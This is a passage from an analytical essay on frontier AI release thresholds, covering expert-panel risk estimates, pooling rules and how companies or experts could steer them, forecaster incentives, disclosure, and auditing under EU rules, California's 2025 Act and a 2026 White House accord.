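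Someone has to judge how large that buffer should be, so even a benchmark trigger rests partly on judgement. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out such buffers. They also find that some companies treat a threshold as a reason to stop a release, and others as a signal to add safeguards. Two companies could therefore report the same score, respond differently, and both say they had kept their commitments.

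Karnofsky also describes an escape clause that would let a company abandon its commitments if a competitor with no such commitments was close to building more capable models. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether this condition was met, since they can't see the competitor's unreleased models.

### Letting risk estimates inform the threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using risk estimates to set capability thresholds in advance. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then estimate the capability level that would push the risk above that limit, and this level becomes the threshold for release decisions. In the biology forecasts, for example, a 1% risk corresponded to about 38% of novices with access to models completing the laboratory tasks. At release, an outsider has to check only a test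 result, and critics have already had time to examine the estimate behind the threshold.

Koessler and colleagues do not want companies to set thresholds from risk estimates alone, because they consider the estimates too unreliable for a strict rule. A company might keep a threshold that looks too high if it has good reason to doubt the estimate, or if the capability has large benefits. Risk estimates could also inform the release decision directly. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto.

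This flexibility suits the quality of the estimates, but it makes the commitment harder to check. An outsider can find out whether a company notified its board, but can't as easily judge whether it gave the estimate enough weight.

Experts surveyed in 2024 wanted outside checks but were undecided about strict rules. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases some of the statements.

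| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| Risk thresholds should inform release decisions | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
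| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The first statement had the highest rating of the 98 in the survey. The statement rated 0.00 was not among the five that divided respondents most, which suggests that its rating did not come from strongly opposed views averaging out. Schuett and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the unreliability of risk estimates.

The survey is weaker evidence for thresholds in general, because it had no question on whether they were a suitable tool. Jonas Schuett co-authored both the survey and the earlier proposal, so the two are not independent. Private-sector respondents were less supportive than others of telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

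### What to settle before the evidence arrives

A company can make a panel's judgement easier to check by fixing the procedure before anyone sees the results. The table gives an example of such a rule.

| What to settle | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Outcome and period | The panel estimates the probability that, within 12 months of release, an event kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened without the model |
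| Who picks the panel | An outside body draws five specialists at random from a published list of 60 |
| Conflicts of interest | Nobody may join who has a financial interest in an AI developer, or whose spouse has one |
| Evidence pack | The panel sees every relevant test result, and the developer cannot change the pack after the first round begins |
| Pooling rule | The organisers take the mean of the final estimates |
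| Action due | If the mean is at least 1%, the developer holds the model back, improves its safeguards and consults a new panel |
| Who may override the result | Only the board, by a recorded vote |
| What the board must publish | The panel's result, the vote and the board's reasons, within ten days |

The first row involves several choices that can change the estimate. A 12-month period fits a company's yearly planning, but Koessler and colleagues point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. The company must also say what it is comparing the model with. If it can assume that competitors will soon release equally dangerous models, its own model will seem to add little risk, and every company can justify a reckless release by saying it expects the others to be reckless.

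The total risk allowed by a limit on each scenario also depends on the number of scenarios. American regulators used to limit the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI developer could do the reverse by splitting one risk into five scenarios and keeping the 1% limit for each. Five scenarios with a risk of 0.8% each would all pass, although their combined risk could be 4%.

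"Release" also needs a definition. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know much less about decisions on internal use. A rule that applies only to public release would not cover this earlier use.

The conflict-of-interest rule would exclude some well-informed people from the panel. Karnofsky, for instance, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of the people who know the latest models best work for developers, so a strict rule would deprive the panel of some expertise. The panel could recover part of it by hearing excluded people, including Karnofsky, as witnesses.

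The developer can prove that it has not changed the evidence pack by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files. Anyone who later receives the files can repeat the calculation, and changing even one letter would produce a different code. The hash doesn't show that the pack was complete, so an auditor would also have to compare the pack with the developer's records of the tests it ran.

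Letting the board override the panel weakens the commitment, but it gives the company a way to deal with a panel that has plainly misread the question. If the board must publish its reasons, outsiders can judge whether the panel did misread it.

### Three rules applied to the same estimates

Suppose the panel gives the five estimates used earlier to compare pooling rules: 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. Their mean is 2.28%, so the illustrative rule stops the release. If the company had instead promised to hold the model when the *median* was at least 1%, it could release the model, because the median is 0.3%.

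Another rule would hold the model if at least two of the five experts answer 1% or more, so that the other three could not outvote two who are worried. The table shows the decision each rule would give with these estimates and how it would change if one expert had answered differently.

| Hold the model if | Original estimates | Highest is 3%, not 10% | Second-highest is 0.5%, not 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
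| The mean is at least 1% | Hold | Release | Hold |
| The median is at least 1% | Release | Release | Release |
| At least two experts answer 1% or more | Hold | Hold | Release |

Under the minority rule, it doesn't matter how far above 1% an answer is, so one alarmist cannot stop a release alone, but two experts who have noticed the same danger can. The exact wording still matters. If the rule were worded "more than 1%" instead of "1% or more", only one of the original answers would count and the company could release the model.

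The required number must also suit the panel's size. Suppose a model is harmless, but each expert independently has a 10% chance of wrongly giving an answer of 1% or more. The chance that at least two do so is about 8% in a panel of five and 61% in a panel of 20. A panel of 20 would need a higher number, such as eight.

A company that considers this too strong a veto could choose a milder consequence. When two experts answer 1% or more, the company might have to delay the release for a month, reply in writing to their reasons and let an outsider run the tests they ask for. Experts in the 2024 survey strongly supported further scrutiny when a model exceeds a risk threshold (1.49) but were neutral about an automatic ban.

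### How people can steer the result

Experts who know the rule can exaggerate to get the decision they want. Under the mean rule, the most worried expert can stop the release with any answer of about 3.6% or more. If that expert answers 10%, the others cannot reverse the result by lowering their answers, because the mean stays at 2% or above. Exaggeration affects the median less. Under the minority rule, the expert who answered exactly 1% could allow the release by answering 0.9% instead.

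Choosing friendly experts can matter more than any of this. If the company replaced the expert who said 10% with one who said 0.3%, the mean would fall to 0.34% and only one answer would reach 1%. All three rules would then allow the release.

Drawing the panel at random prevents the company from hand-picking its members, but a small panel can still be unrepresentative by chance. If 20% of the specialists on a long list are very worried, a random panel of five will include none of them about 33% of the time. With 15 members, this falls to about 4%. Whoever compiles the list can also bias it, so outsiders need to see the list and the criteria for joining it.

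Even honest experts can give a misleadingly low figure if the question is narrow enough. A company might ask for the probability of "a confirmed attack whose perpetrators relied mainly on the model". Investigators could rarely confirm that, so the experts would be right to answer with a very low number. An outside reviewer should therefore approve the wording before the panel meets.

Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into steps and asking a different group of experts about each step. For a biological attack, one group might estimate the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it. Nobody would then know which answer would push the total over the limit. But mixing different experts' answers can lower the average, as in the ransomware calculation.

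### Forecasts that nobody can score

Scoring the experts' forecasts afterwards might encourage honesty, but only forecasts low enough to allow a release get tested. If the panel estimates a 2% chance of harm and the company withholds the model, nobody learns what a release would have done. A panel's record may therefore reveal dangers it underestimated, but not releases it stopped needlessly.

This is known as the decision-market problem, after markets in which people bet on the results of different options and the organiser chooses the option with the best forecast. Such an arrangement can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the company pays an expert $100 × (1 − Brier score) if it releases the model and nothing if it doesn't, because the forecast then can't be scored. The expert believes the risk is 2% and knows her forecast will decide whether the model is released. If she says 2%, the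 company withholds the model and she gets nothing, but if she says 0.9%, the company releases it and she can expect about $98.

The theoretical remedy is to leave every decision partly to chance. Let r be the probability that the company releases the model after hearing the forecast. If it does, it divides the expert's ordinary payment by r. Her expected payment is then

r × (ordinary payment / r) + (1 − r) × 0 = ordinary payment

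Since r cancels out, the expert gains nothing by influencing the decision and does best by reporting what she believes.

This works only if r is never zero, so the company must sometimes release a model that its panel considers too dangerous. Even with r at 1%, it would release about one in every 100 such models. It would be exposing the public to a danger it had just identified, solely to give its forecasters a reason to be honest. It would also learn very little, because a model with a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe will usually not cause one.

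A safer approach is to pay experts a fixed fee and score them on questions that will have answers whatever the company decides. They might predict the result of a laboratory trial already under way, or how often a red team will get past the safeguards in a test environment. These would serve as seed questions, with the same limits as the ones used on Montserrat.

### What a company can publish

The company can publish much of what outsiders need to check the procedure without doing harm. This includes the question, the list from which it drew the panel, the declared conflicts, the pooling rule, the action it took, and the first and final estimates without names. In a panel of five, colleagues might guess who estimated 10%, so the company may want to name the wider list but not the five people drawn from it.

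Publishing the experts' reasons needs more care because they may describe a successful jailbreak, an unrepaired flaw in widely used software or the step in making a weapon where the model helped most. The company could publish a more general summary, such as "two experts doubted that account bans would stop a determined group". An outside reviewer bound to secrecy could read the full reasons and publish a short letter stating whether the summary was fair and whether the company had followed its procedure. Closure letters in seismic hazard studies serve a similar purpose.

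### What auditors can check under current rules

In the European Union, providers that follow the Code of Practice must report how they reached their decision, so the AI Office could compare a panel's result with what the provider did.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must keep the full version for five years. The Act does not require an audit, but the state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. A voluntary rule about expert panels would therefore become enforceable if a developer included it in its framework.

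The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for audits. Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the auditor's reports (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The accord is not legally enforceable, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Trump described the approach as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

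On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). An auditor could therefore start a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells such assessments, raises the further question of who audits the auditors in *Schellman CEO*.

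None of the accord's four layers requires a company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or to say when it would withhold a model. But the auditor is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, and those controls could include a rule based on a panel's estimate. The auditor could then check how the outside body drew the panel, whether the evidence pack was complete, whether the organisers calculated the mean correctly and how the board voted. The auditor could establish whether the company had done what it promised to do at an estimate of 2.28%, but not whether the estimate was right.
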